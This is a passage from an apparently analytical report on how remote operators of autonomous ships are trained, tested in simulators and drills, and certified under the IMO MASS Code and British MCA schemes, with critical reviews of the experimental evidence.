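3. Describe the limits of the link and the display, and rate how much of the sensory impression and the information is lost ashore.
4. Name the competences that could make up for the loss.
5. Compare these with STCW, and mark what regulators should add, strengthen or remove.

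The course of another ship is one of the 43 items on the list. An officer on board reads it from the radar, the electronic chart and the other ship's identification signal, and can also see which way that ship's bow is pointing. An operator ashore sees the bow on a screen, where it may be only a few pixels wide. Experts gave this loss of information the worst rating on both scales. The operator therefore needs to be better at confirming information from limited sources, and regulators might strengthen the STCW item on radar navigation.

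The experts were three ship's masters who had taught cadets on training ships for 15 to 22 years. They visited a remote control centre, answered questions in writing and in interviews, and then agreed on every result in two group discussions. They considered a ship of about 3,000 gross tonnage in coastal waters, by day and in clear weather. The operator and a look-out were ashore, and the ship had no more automation than an ordinary one.

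Fourteen of the 43 items received the worst rating on both scales. They include visibility, wind, and the position, speed, distance and course of other ships. They also include the ship's own position and compass course, which is surprising because Yoshida and colleagues assumed that all electronic navigation data would reach the operator without delay or trouble. The experts said they judge other ships and objects mainly by eye and use instruments to confirm what they see. Some of the ratings may therefore reflect the habits of experienced officers more than a lack of data ashore.

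The experts named eight additional competences:

- recognising the necessary information on the displays
- checking its accuracy
- understanding how the sea is affecting the ship's motion
- picking out the most dangerous ship or object in heavy traffic
- responding immediately to alarms
- predicting what will happen next
- taking backup action when the moving picture is interrupted
- finding the source of a fault in the ship's electronic navigation system

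They thought that seven of the eight required more watchkeeping experience at sea than a newly qualified officer has. The exception was taking backup action when the picture is interrupted. Officers on conventional ships never face this problem, so Yoshida and colleagues suggest training with simulators or virtual reality. Existing STCW requirements don't cover the data communications involved. This supports the training method in the example, although three people's agreement is not evidence that the training works.

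One expert pointed out that operators have to work in the opposite way from how he had learned and taught. Cadets learn to trust their senses first, whereas operators depend mostly on instruments. He still thought only people with experience at sea could cope with this.

The method has other limits. Yoshida and colleagues chose additional competence as the remedy before they began, so their analysis cannot show that a better camera would be a better answer. One of the experts similarly said that competence has to go together with staffing and technology. Yoshida and colleagues also left out fires, cyberattacks and search and rescue, so the rows for emergency procedures and firefighting are empty in their comparison with STCW. These blanks do not mean that nothing needs to change. They also rated how much information is lost but not how much harm the loss could do.

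### Starting from tasks or from risk

Most lists of requirements for remote operators start from the work operators do. EMSA's CMOROC study, for example, derived competences from the processes of a ROC. This approach covers ordinary duties thoroughly and gives each competence a clear purpose. However, it doesn't show which tasks matter most, and it can miss events outside normal work. An analyst who lists the duties of a normal watch might never think of the false distress signal that tied for first place in the Korean study.

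By contrast, an analysis that starts from risk sets priorities, but only among the hazards that somebody thought of. None of the 92 Korean scenarios concerns one shore operator handing a ship to another, although Kondo's task-based requirements include this. A competency that prevents many small problems, as careful record-keeping probably does, can also score low on each individual hazard.

Schipper and Hijdra combine the two. Using the Formal Safety Assessment method, they divided safe navigation into goals and tasks, observed remote operation both on board a vessel and in a ROC, and asked how each task could fail if performed from shore. They identified 11 areas of risk, from voyage planning to fire detection. They define risk by the failure of a task and its goal because they consider the accidents that might follow too unpredictable. This works well for finding weak points, but an assessor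 dividing limited training time would still need to estimate how severe the consequences could be.

The changeover of control shows why it helps to combine a task list with an analysis of failures. On a vessel with no safe automatic mode, Schipper and Hijdra would not give the shore operator a button that ends remote control at once. The operator has to keep navigating until somebody in the wheelhouse takes over. They conclude that operators need training for this. A task list would probably include "transfer control to the vessel", but it took an analysis of the failure to show that the operator must learn not to stop navigating before somebody has taken over.

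Kondo describes simulator trials in which Japanese research teams had people monitor one ship or several. The teams drafted their requirements using the trial results, task analysis and a model of how seafarers process information. This gives the draft a firmer basis than expert discussion alone, at least for the situations in the trials.

An assessor can combine the two approaches in a grid, with tasks in the rows and hazards in the columns, marking each cell where a mistake in the task could cause the hazard or fail to stop it. An empty column means no task covers the hazard, so either a technical safeguard deals with it or nothing does. An empty row may mean the task needs only brief training, or that the panel has overlooked a hazard. Tasks with many marks deserve attention even if none of the marked hazards ranks high.

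### How much training, and how often

Risk ought to influence how thoroughly operators learn a skill and how often they practise it, but existing proposals offer little guidance on how. Park and colleagues want STCW to include revalidation cycles for remote operators but do not suggest an interval. The draft curricula that Kondo presents describe course content but not how soon operators should repeat the courses. None of the Korean, Japanese, Dutch or British work discussed here provides a validated way to convert a risk index into hours of training or a refresher interval. Until such a method exists, assessors have to rely on reasoning and local measurements.

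Military training designers often sort tasks by difficulty, importance and frequency, and a similar approach would suit a ROC. It is important not to confuse two kinds of frequency. A hazard that rarely occurs has a lower risk index, but operators also get little practice in dealing with it, so the skill is more likely to fade. The following scheme is a suggestion that nobody has tested on remote operators:

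| | Operators do it often on watch | Operators rarely do it on watch |
|---|---|---|
| **An error could cause severe harm** | Train to a fixed standard, then check performance on watch | Train to a fixed standard under time pressure, with regular refreshers |
| **An error would cause minor harm** | Learn mostly on the job | Provide a briefing and a written procedure |

The frozen picture belongs in the top right-hand cell. Harmless freezes may happen every hour, but operators seldom have to manoeuvre during one. If harmless freezes are frequent, operators might even learn to wait.

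A refresher interval can come from the acceptable error rate, if the assessor knows how fast the skill fades. One simple assumption is that the benefit of training declines exponentially:

error rate after t months = U − (U − A) × e^(−t/τ)

U is the error rate without training, A is the rate just after training, and τ (tau) describes how slowly the skill fades. Suppose U is 10%, A is 1% and τ is 24 months. Operators should have a refresher before their error rate passes the acceptable limit:

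- With a limit of 2%, the interval is 24 × ln(0.09 ÷ 0.08), or 2.8 months.
- With a limit of 5%, it is 24 × ln(0.09 ÷ 0.05), or about 14 months.

The 2% limit calculated earlier applies to a ship without onboard collision avoidance. A system that prevented 60% of the collisions would raise the limit to 5%, and operators could go five times as long between refreshers. With the system that prevents 90%, the limit is 20%, which even untrained operators would meet. This hazard alone would then not justify a refresher, although operators might need the skill for other hazards.

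Both intervals depend heavily on τ, and halve if the skill fades twice as fast. A company can estimate τ by giving operators an unannounced simulator test three, six or 12 months after the course and combining the results from many operators. Each operator should take the test only once, because the test is itself a form of practice. Until it has an estimate, the company could start with short intervals and lengthen them only if performance holds up.

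### When to repeat the analysis

A requirement is only as good as the description of the operation behind it. Kondo's outline sets the operational design domain and the concept of operations for each ship separately, so a chain worked out for one ship may not fit another. Yoshida and colleagues likewise expect different results for other levels of automation and other areas. The following changes would affect the example:

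- **Automation:** if new software avoids crossing ships by itself, the operator's main task changes from steering to checking the software. The error that matters might then be an unnecessary override.
- **Crewing:** if a ship that used to have an officer on board sails without one, nobody on the bridge can correct a late order from ashore. More operator errors will cause harm, so the acceptable error rate falls.
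- **Number of ships:** an operator who watches three ships may take longer to notice that one picture has frozen, and has to hand over the other two before concentrating on it.
- **Area:** the case study by Yoshida and colleagues assumed mobile phone networks near the coast. They warn that a ship using satellite communication in the open ocean may be unable to send a moving picture at all.
- **Speed:** at a closing speed of 30 knots instead of 20, the ships cover the nautical mile before the latest turning point in two minutes. After the one-minute reserve, the operator has 60 seconds instead of 120. A candidate who passed the old test comfortably could fail the new one.

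After a change, the assessor can restart the analysis at the first step in the chain that it affects and work forward from there. A higher speed changes the pass mark but not the task or the competency. New automation may change every step after the hazard.

Operating records can also show that an assumption was wrong from the start. Park and colleagues suggest that ROCs track the number of alarms per operator, the time taken to recover from degraded states and the frequency of safe handovers, and use these figures in later risk reviews. For the frozen picture, the company should also count how often the link fails while another ship is close. If that happens 20 times a year instead of five, the acceptable error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%. Training alone is unlikely to achieve that, so the owner would have to reconsider the link, the automation or the route.

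## Testing operators in simulators and drills

A pass mark such as "correct order within 120 seconds" is useful only if an assessor can measure it. Zhang and colleagues argue that operators should qualify by showing what they can do, not just by completing a course. They want evidence from simulator runs with poor sensor data, a delayed link, several ships and an emergency handover. Few researchers have tested people under such conditions, and some of those who used a simulator published only the participants' opinions.

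### What a test has to measure

In a takeover, an operator has to notice the problem, understand it, take control in time, manoeuvre safely and keep other people informed. Someone can do one of these well and another badly, so an assessor should score them separately. Cheng and colleagues, whose ferry experiment supplied the simulator error rates in an earlier section, used these measures:

| What the operator has to do | How the researchers measured it |
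|---|---|
| Notice the danger | Asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed it |
| Take control in time | Counted the seconds from the start of the hazard to the switch to manual control |
| Take control with enough room | Calculated the distance to each of two other boats at that moment |
| Have a plan | Asked participants afterwards whether they had one and followed it |
| Manoeuvre safely | Found the shortest distance to each boat after the takeover |

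The researchers set the minimum safe distance at 15.4 metres, the combined length of the ferry and one other boat. The simulator recorded positions, speeds and headings five times a second, so others can check the times and distances. The answers about noticing and planning are weaker evidence, because people who have just avoided a collision may wrongly believe they planned it. The list also has no measure of communication.

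How well operators understand a situation is harder to measure than how quickly they take over. In SAGAT, an established technique, the assessor freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks operators where the other ships are and what they will do next. In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues applied SAGAT to remote operators whose system breaks down. Because the pause interrupts the task, assessors need separate runs to time the takeover.

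Eye tracking avoids the interruption, but it shows only where people look, not how they interpret what they see. Mao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Eye Behavior for Marine Operation Training*, compared novices with an "expert zone", the pattern of experts' eye movements during a crane lift. A ROC has few experts who could provide such a standard. Eye tracking also loses data. *Eye Tracking for Assessment of Situational Awareness in Bridge Resource Management Training* reports 45 recordings of cadets and officers, of which the researchers analysed 35. That loss is acceptable in research, but in an examination it would leave about one candidate in five without a result.

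Most researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task and their own performance, effort and frustration. Others record heart rate or brain activity. *Towards advanced decision making support for shipping safety* used brain imaging to predict how well people would decide in a collision-avoidance exercise. These measures can help designers find which screens or situations overload people. They are a poor basis for passing or failing candidates, because someone who finds an exercise exhausting may still handle it safely.

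Assessors still have to judge communication and teamwork by watching. At least two of them should score the same recordings independently, and simple agreement between them can mislead. Suppose two assessors each pass 80% of candidates and agree on 80% of them. If they had scored at random, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

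kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between assessors, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At 0.375, whether a borderline candidate passes depends a good deal on who assesses them. Clearer criteria would help, such as "told the other ship the direction of the turn before starting it" instead of "communicated effectively".

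### The Norwegian ferry experiment

The most useful performance data come from an experiment with 16 navigators and 16 gamers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reported by Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Each participant dealt with two critical events, one that the automation detected before handing over control and one that the participant had to detect. The researchers varied the participants' background, the number of ferries, the time available, the time spent watching beforehand (5 or 30 minutes) and whether a decision support system was available.

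Cheng and colleagues analysed the collision risk in more detail. In their scenario, a ferry crossing a canal stops to let one boat pass, which leaves it in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The second boat starts roughly 51 metres away when the operator has 20 seconds to act, and 154 metres away when the operator has 60. If the operator does nothing, the second boat hits the ferry.

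The table shows the proportion of participants who took control before the collision.

| | 20 seconds, with warning | 20 seconds, no warning | 60 seconds, with or without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, fewer than ten other boats | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, 15 other boats | 75% | 0% | 100% |

Available time (p < 0.0001), the warning (p ≈ 0.007) and the number of ferries and boats (p ≈ 0.035) all had statistically significant effects on takeover time.

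The percentages are uncertain because the experiment was small. If the researchers spread the 32 trials evenly over the eight combinations, each percentage comes from four people, and the table contains six late takeovers (19% of trials). But the article also mentions ten sessions (31%) in which the collision came before the takeover, and does not explain the difference. Anyone who uses an error rate from this experiment should allow for at least that much uncertainty.

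Everyone given 60 seconds took control, but not all of them did it well. In the researchers' model, the probability of an adequate takeover, meaning one both in time and at a safe distance from the two boats, is 69% with 60 seconds and 20% with 20 seconds. Averaged over all conditions, the manoeuvre after the takeover was adequate in only 12% of cases, inadequate in 75% and a failure in 13%. The standard was strict, since an adequate manoeuvre required a plan as well as a safe distance from both boats. Even so, an assessor who recorded only the time of the takeover would have passed many people who handled the ship poorly.

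Navigators and gamers performed about equally well. Veitch and colleagues conclude that both groups had useful skills and neither excelled. This result is limited evidence in the dispute over sea time. With 16 people in each group, a simple comparison of passes and failures could detect only a large difference. If no gamer had failed, at least five navigators would have had to fail for the difference to be significant on the usual test. The task also suited gamers because it involved steering a small, slow ferry with a joystick. It did not require judging a large ship's stopping distance or agreeing a manoeuvre with a pilot by radio.

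The finding also changed between versions. In a preprint with the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that background did affect performance in combination with the number of ferries and the decision support, and that the effect favoured gamers. The published abstract no longer mentions this. Both versions report effects of time, number of ferries and decision support, which is a reason to trust those results more.

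These times do not apply to a cargo ship, which needs far longer to turn or stop. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, uses expert knowledge to estimate how long an operator needs to take over an ocean-going merchant ship safely. Such estimates can help an assessor choose trial conditions, but the pass mark should come from timed runs that use the ship's own handling data.

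Tests with real vessels are even rarer. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five participants overrode the automation of a research vessel during a sea trial. The researchers interviewed them about situational awareness, workload, trust and the clarity of the display, but did not score their performance. The participants only imagined being responsible for ten ferries, so the trial gives no evidence that one person can handle that many.

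### Faults that nobody announces

In half of the Norwegian conditions, a warning alerted the operator to the problem. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), a Newcastle University study, tested what happens when automation fails without an immediate warning. Sixty seafarers each kept a 30-minute watch in a bridge simulator with the autopilot on and paperwork to complete. After 12.5 minutes, the gyrocompass began to drift, and the ship turned to port by one degree a minute while the main heading display stayed at 270 degrees. A second gyrocompass showed the true heading. An alarm for leaving the planned track sounded only at 25 minutes.

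Before the watch, half of the participants saw a five-minute video on situational awareness, complacency and the tendency to trust automation too much. The other half saw a video on autopilots, electronic charts and radar. Each group had 15 qualified officers and 15 cadets.

| What participants did | Behavioural video (30 people) | Technical video (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault and called the captain | 15 | 3 |
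| Switched the autopilot to the working gyrocompass | 5 | 3 |
| Also asked the engineers to test the steering gear, completing the diagnosis | 2 | 1 |

The two groups differed greatly in recognition, with 15 successes in one and 3 in the other. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a probability of about 0.0015 that chance alone would produce a gap this wide. Only nine of the 60 recognised the fault before the alarm.

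Two people completed the diagnosis in one group and one in the other, which does not support the researchers' further conclusion that the behavioural video improved diagnosis. Among those who recognised the fault, all three with technical training switched to the working gyrocompass, compared with five of the 15 with behavioural training. Three people are too few to show that the technical video helped, but the results suggest that noticing a fault and knowing what to do about it are separate skills, which a test should score separately.

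The main result also calls for caution. Someone who enters a simulator just after watching a video about trusting automation too much may well guess that the automation is about to fail. The researchers acknowledge that the training came immediately before the exercise and suggest repeating the test after a day or a week. They had no untrained group for comparison. The article also contains a reporting error. It states that 40% of technically trained qualified officers reacted before the alarm, which is impossible if only three technically trained people recognised the fault at all.

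The questionnaires may be the most instructive part for an assessor, because neither could have been used to pick out the 42 people who let the ship drift off course. After the exercise, participants answered questions about their own ship, other traffic, alarms and faults, for a maximum of nine points. Those who had missed the fault scored slightly higher than those who had recognised it, but the difference was not significant. The two groups also rated their workload similarly.

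*Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incident* (2026) offers some evidence that awareness training helps. Seafarers in a bridge simulator received false satellite positions, as they might during a cyberattack. Those trained in situational awareness scored higher on a combined performance index and completed a larger share of their passages safely. The safe passages are the clearer result, because a combined index depends on how the researchers weight its parts. Both experiments used a simulated bridge, and a remote operator would have fewer independent cues that something was wrong.

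### The Japanese single-ship study

In June 2026, Yuki Kato of Japan's Marine Technical College reported an experiment designed specifically for remote operators. It is the second part of the study that Kondo introduced and uses the same two levels of operator, with Level 2 responsible for evasive action.

Sixteen certificated deck officers took part in pairs. In the first exercise, they monitored a container ship from a simulated ROC and had to avoid a collision after an alert from the autonomous navigation system. In the second, they steered the ship remotely with communication delays. The scenario diagram shows a delay of 30 seconds, although the assumptions behind the study limit interruptions to two seconds. Conditions were fairly calm seas, daylight and at least ten nautical miles of visibility.

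The system was set to request help when another ship would pass too close within 12 minutes. That is 12 times the longer period in the Norwegian experiment, so the Japanese operators had a different kind of task, with time to discuss what to do. The simulator had separate stations for remote monitoring, remote control and handling the ship on board. It could presumably have recorded how long each pair took and how close the ships came, but the published results don't include these figures.

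After each exercise, the officers filled in a questionnaire, rating proposed competencies on a seven-point scale from very unnecessary to very necessary. The average for every item at both levels was significantly above the neutral point of 4, and Kato concludes that the results support the need for every item.

This test is easy to pass. With 16 people and a typical spread of one point, an average of about 4.44 would be enough, although it is closer to "neutral" than to the next point on the scale. The researchers had also taken the items from the STCW table for watchkeeping officers, earlier experiments and the literature, so there was already reason to think each one necessary. The questionnaire would have been more informative with a few items that remote operators almost certainly don't need, because if the officers had rated those as necessary too, their approval of the rest would mean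 little.

The advice on experience has a weaker basis. Kato suggests that Level 2 operators may need more than five years at sea, based on how two groups of officers classified the competencies as technical, human or conceptual skills. Eleven officers had at least five years of experience and five had less. The more experienced group tended to connect Level 2 work with broader judgements about the ship and the voyage. This shows a difference in how the groups think about the job, but the study did not compare how well they did it.

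The 11 more experienced participants also held higher ranks. Nine were captains, one was a pilot and one was a chief officer, while the other five participants were second and third officers. Captains may take a broader view because they have commanded ships, regardless of their years at sea. The results also cannot be tied to five years in particular, because nine of the 11 had more than ten. Every participant had been to sea for at least two years, so the study cannot show that a Level 1 operator needs seagoing experience, although Kato calls it essential for both levels.

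Kato notes that the five-year figure assumes two people working together ashore. Operators might need less experience if they worked with a crew on board, or if better systems made up for what they cannot sense from shore. An assessor should therefore not copy the figure into the requirements for a ROC with different crewing.

Tests could follow the distinction between Level 1 and Level 2 operators. Officers associated Level 1 with practical tasks such as reading the weather from a display, identifying hazards and talking to other ships. Kato recommends procedural training for these tasks and discussion of decisions for Level 2. In a test, a Level 1 candidate would have to detect and report planted hazards, while a Level 2 candidate would have to decide when to act on incomplete reports. Each should also work with an unfamiliar partner in at least one run, because a strong Level 2 operator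 can hide a weak Level 1 operator's mistakes.

### How many ships one operator can watch

In the third part of Kondo's study, Koji Murai of Tokyo University of Marine Science and Technology had one experienced captain monitor four ships. The captain watched replayed navigation data, charts, pictures and sound in six scenarios over two days while wearing an eye tracker and sensors for heart activity and body movement. The captain's gaze depended on how congested the sea area was, and mental workload stayed stable. Murai concludes that monitoring several ships requires experience with both the ships and the sea area.

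The experiment tested only one captain, so its results cannot show what other operators could manage. It also did not compare the captain with somebody who did not know the ships or the area, which is the comparison needed to support Murai's conclusion. The recordings could not respond to the captain, so the experiment did not test a takeover. A stable workload can mean that four ships are manageable, but one would also expect it from somebody who has not noticed a problem.

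The trial did help to identify skills for a later test. One proposed skill is combining information that arrives with different delays. If the radar data from one ship are two seconds old and its camera picture is ten seconds old, another vessel can appear in two places, and the operator has to work out where it is now. Man and Persson, writing about ROCs for electric ferries, warn that an operator may also attribute one ship's information to another. An examiner can test for that mistake by giving two ships similar names and traffic.

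Older proposals for how many ships one operator can monitor rest on little testing. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) traced the suggestion of six ships per operator to MUNIN, a European research project, but found no account of how the project had tested it. The operator would watch each ship closely for five minutes in turn, then monitor all six passively for 30 minutes. If the cycle repeats, each ship goes 55 minutes between close looks and, at 12 knots, covers 11 nautical miles in that time.

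In an experiment for a master's thesis, Arholm had 13 people monitor one, three or six simulated ships. The first scenario was uneventful, to build trust in the automation, and the other three contained incidents. People with three or six ships reported lower situational awareness and a higher workload than people with one, but each group had only four or five people. Arholm attributes these results partly to the display, so a better display might let one person monitor more ships. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* also found difficulties among six participants supervising simulated cargo ships, even though its system combined parts that the researchers assumed to be reliable.

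In the Norwegian experiment, three ferries were harder than one, but participants with three ferries also had to watch 15 other boats, compared with fewer than ten for those with one. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more ferries from that of heavier traffic.

Regulators and companies may want to accept a narrower operational design domain in exchange for more ships per team, or the reverse. Kondo proposes narrowing the domain as the number of ships per team rises. One ship in Kondo's outline may operate with up to three other vessels within a set distance when its operators watch only that ship. The limit falls to one vessel when they watch two ships, and to none when they watch three or four. The same ship is normally barred only from Tokyo Bay and the Seto Inland Sea, but it must be in the open sea when its operators also watch another ship.

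The principle is sensible, but researchers can't determine the missing distances from any of these experiments. They would have to vary the number of ships and the amount of traffic separately, and include the moment when one ship gets into difficulty. The operators then keep that ship and immediately pass the others to another pair. Whether one pair can safely handle four ships therefore depends partly on how quickly another pair can take over three of them.

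### A fire drill with six people

Simulators are less suited to testing whether people can physically do everything a procedure requires. Sakurai (2026), in *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing*, reports a drill on the new container ship *Genbu*, part of the MEGURI2040 programme, at its berth in Tokuyama on 29 October 2025. The drill tested a crew on board, not remote operators, and was meant to show whether six people could handle an engine room fire. Similar ships now carry eight or nine.

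The crew had ten minutes to confirm the fire, go to their stations, shut off equipment, close the dampers and doors, and release carbon dioxide into the engine room. The gas puts out a fire by displacing oxygen, so it can kill anyone still inside. The master therefore has to account for the whole crew before ordering the release. The drill did not test whether the gas would put out the fire.

The crew ran the basic scenario twice. In a third run, the first engineer was injured and out of contact, and the others had to search for the engineer while fighting the fire. Times are in minutes and seconds from the alarm.

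| Event | Plan | First run | Second run | Run with casualty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to go to fire stations | 3:00 | 2:41 | 2:12 | 3:31 |
| Report that the first engineer is missing | – | – | – | 4:50 |
| Dampers closed | – | 5:07 | 4:52 | 10:06 |
| Roll call | 8:00 | 6:02 | 6:08 | Omitted |
| Order to release the gas | 9:00 | 6:07 | 6:15 | Omitted |
| Gas released | 10:00 | 7:27 | 7:28 | 11:32 |

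Both basic runs met the target with about two and a half minutes to spare. The crew tightened the roll call and the sharing of information before the second run, and Sakurai concludes from the almost identical times that safety and speed are compatible. But the extra checks probably did take time. According to the log, the crew took 4 minutes 46 seconds from the order to go to fire stations until the release in the first run, and 5 minutes 16 seconds in the second. The total times were almost identical because the crew gave that order 29 seconds sooner in the second run. A better roll call is worth an extra 30 seconds, but a planner should allow for that time.

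In the run with a casualty, the crew missed the target by 92 seconds, but their omissions were more serious than the delay. After they reported at 8 minutes 45 seconds that the first engineer was conscious again, nobody confirmed where all six people were, and nobody clearly ordered the gas release. In a real fire, the gas could have killed a rescuer who had gone back inside. An assessor who only timed the run would have missed these omissions and would have passed the crew if they had been two minutes faster.

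Some steps should therefore be compulsory. A crew that releases the gas without a roll call should fail even if it finishes in six minutes. The equivalent for a remote operator might be confirming which ship the controls are connected to before giving a rudder order.

Sakurai presents the drill as evidence about one ship under set conditions. No run used the usual eight or nine people, so the drill cannot show that six are as safe as a full crew. A full crew might also have omitted the roll call. The ship was also moored, so nobody had to keep it clear of traffic during the fire.

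### Testing failures in combination

The *Genbu* crew passed the basic drill twice, but this did not predict what happened when somebody was hurt. The injury added a search and rescue and removed the person who was supposed to confirm the fire on the spot and help with the gas. The master had to reassign that work while directing two emergencies.

The Norwegian ferry data show a similar pattern. With 20 seconds available, 75% of participants took over in time when they had three ferries and a warning, and 75% did when they had one ferry and no warning. If the two difficulties acted independently, about 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% should have succeeded with three ferries and no warning, but none of the four people in that condition did. Chance would produce such a result about 4% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. A plausible reason for the pattern may be that a warning matters most to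 someone who is looking at another ship.

An assessor cannot test every combination. Ten possible failures make 45 pairs, and at 14 error-free runs for each pair, the number needed in the earlier example to support an error rate below 20%, that would be 630 runs. The combinations to choose first are those in which two problems need the same person at the same time, or in which one problem removes the safeguard against the other. In a ROC, these could include:

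- a frozen picture on one ship while another ship raises an alarm
- a Level 2 operator who falls ill during an evasive manoeuvre
- a ship in difficulty when the pair who should take over the others are already busy

The last of these is worth testing early, because Kondo's arrangement for several ships depends on the other pair being free. The examiner should occupy that pair with a realistic problem and record how long the remaining ships go unwatched.

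If good operators keep failing a combined test, more training may be the wrong response. Sakurai suggests considering equipment that physically prevents mistakes when a situation is too complex for people's judgement and attention. On *Genbu*, this might be a lock that blocks the gas until the master has confirmed the roll call. It could delay the release if the master were the casualty, so the crew would need to repeat the drill with the lock fitted and the master out of action.

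## Certifying operators under international and national rules

The flag state, the government of the country whose flag a ship flies, decides who may control the ship from ashore. Passing a simulator test does not by itself entitle anyone to do so. The flag state can apply the MASS Code, write its own rules or accept a private scheme, and the requirements for operators differ considerably between these options.

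### What the MASS Code expects

STCW was written for people who serve on ships. In 2023 an IMO working group took the position that it applies to any seafarers on board an autonomous ship but not to masters and operators in a ROC, as Marine Link (2023) reported. IMO therefore had to cover people ashore in the Code.

In chapter 14, on manning, training and watchkeeping, IMO included two provisions that are awkward to reconcile. A flag state "may" consider STCW standards for roles in a ROC, but remote operators should have qualifications at a level "not less than" STCW requires. The most likely reading is that a flag state can choose whether to apply STCW formally ashore, but operators have to match its standard either way. IMO does not explain how someone without an STCW certificate could show that they match it. One flag state might insist on the certificate and another might accept other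 evidence, and both could defend their choice.

Besides the STCW level, chapter 14 expects operators to have:

- shown that they can perform the functions of their level of responsibility
- additional training in remote operations, with an evaluation of what they learned
- enough understanding of the systems in the ROC and on the ship to operate them safely
- familiarisation with the particular ship and ROC, and with their own routine and emergency duties, when the company assigns them to a ship
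- taken part in the training and drills that the ship needs, where these involve the ROC

Under Chapter 14, a company should not give operators any task that they cannot carry out safely from the ROC, whatever their qualifications. The chapter contains no minimum hours, pass marks or simulator requirements.

A flag state may also treat the ROC as part of the bridge or engine room, so that STCW's watchkeeping rules cover its staff. Elsewhere in the Code, IMO wants remote operators to help validate the ship's systems in realistic situations before the systems are approved. An assessor could use those trials to watch future operators using the actual equipment.

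### Certificates for the ship and the centre

Under the Code, the ship has a safety certificate and the ROC has a separate certificate for each ship it operates, but there is no international certificate for the operator. The operator's qualifications matter mainly through the minimum safe manning document, which lists the people a ship needs, the posts the crew fill on board and the posts the company may fill ashore.

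A ROC that operates several ships needs one such document for each ship and a master plan for its watches. Every flag state that issued a document has to approve the plan, so a ROC with three ships under three flags could have to satisfy three governments, each with its own view of what counts as the STCW level. A company that wants to move operators between ships should settle this before it pays for their training.

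### Where the master must be

The master may work from a ROC only when no "crew or persons" are on board. Read literally, this requires a master on board even if the only other person there is a technician doing a day's repairs. The Norwegian companies that hope to move the captain ashore could therefore do so only if nobody else stayed on board.

Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time. Whoever takes over command should have enough time to build situational awareness and get to know the ship and the ROC. Chapter 14 does not limit how many ships one master may command at once, but the master's duties do, because a master who has taken direct control of one ship can do little for the others.

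The Code also allows a flag state to count masters' and officers' experience in a ROC as equivalent to sea service when they renew their certificates. This applies only to renewal, so it does not settle whether new operators need to have been to sea. It also means that an officer could spend five years ashore, renew a certificate and return to a conventional bridge. By then, skills such as keeping a look-out from the windows may have faded. An owner who relies on the crew on board to correct errors made ashore should check when those officers last stood a watch at sea.

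### When the rules become binding

IMO invited governments to apply the Code from 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships within the scope of SOLAS, the main convention on ship safety, and IMO also invited governments to apply it as far as practicable to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage. The provisions use "should" throughout, because the Code is not yet mandatory. When it adopted the Code, IMO announced these next steps:

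| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee re-establishes its working group to develop a framework for an experience-building phase |
| 2028 | Work on a mandatory code, using that experience |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adoption of the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | Entry into force |

The experience-building phase is the part of this plan most likely to change the training provisions. If companies record how their operators performed as well as which courses they attended, IMO could use those records as the basis for a stricter chapter 14.

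IMO is also reviewing the whole of STCW, the convention on seafarers. The timetable for the Code includes a new chapter of SOLAS, the convention on ships, but no amendment to STCW, so a binding standard for remote operators could arrive through SOLAS before STCW includes any mention of them. Anyone planning a course that will still be running in 2032 would benefit from following both the review and the Code, starting with the report of the December session.

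### The rules that apply in Britain now

Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) has published both current guidance and a more detailed pilot scheme, so British requirements are easy to misread. The current guidance, marine guidance note *MGN 703* (2024), covers uncrewed vessels certified under the Workboat Code, Britain's safety code for small commercial vessels. Remote operators need the same certificates as the crew of a comparable crewed vessel. Before keeping a watch, they must also complete training in remote operations, radio, cyber security, the company's procedures, and the particular vessel and ROC.

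An annex lists topics for training in remote operations, such as setting priorities when the link deteriorates and handing over to a back-up ROC. Owners should consider the relevant topics, but the annex gives no criteria for judging an operator's performance. The master must be physically present in a ROC and ready to take control. For vessels outside this guidance, the MCA has assessed operators' training case by case when approving a project.

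Colleges can ask the MCA to recognise a course. Marine Link's *SeaBot Maritime MASS Remote Operator Training Course Recognized* (2026) reports that the MCA assessed one while it was running at the University of Plymouth. The recognition applies only to the Plymouth course, so an employer should check where a candidate trained as well as who ran the training.

The newer scheme is MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025). Colleges can already use it to seek approval for courses, but it is voluntary, so nobody needs one of its certificates to operate a vessel. MGN 703 continues to apply unchanged during the pilot. MCA's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) states that operators "must at minimum" hold one of the new certificates, but this is a condition of the scheme, not of British law. The MCA may make the certificate compulsory later.

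### How the British pilot works

The pilot scheme has two levels. According to the MCA's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025), an operator at the operational level may take charge of a navigational watch, but only an operator at the management level may be master. The scheme does not cover engineers, but EMSA has competence tables for them.

Candidates need a seagoing qualification before they start. The MCA accepts certificates under the Workboat Code or STCW, and certain deck officers' certificates for fishing vessels. MCA's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) then sets out three phases:

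| Phase | Minimum time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I: operational course | 40 hours of teaching and assessment | Operational certificate |
| II: service in a ROC | 120 hours over at least 15 days | Completed record book, with testimonials from the master and the company |
| III: management course | 40 hours of teaching and assessment | Management certificate |

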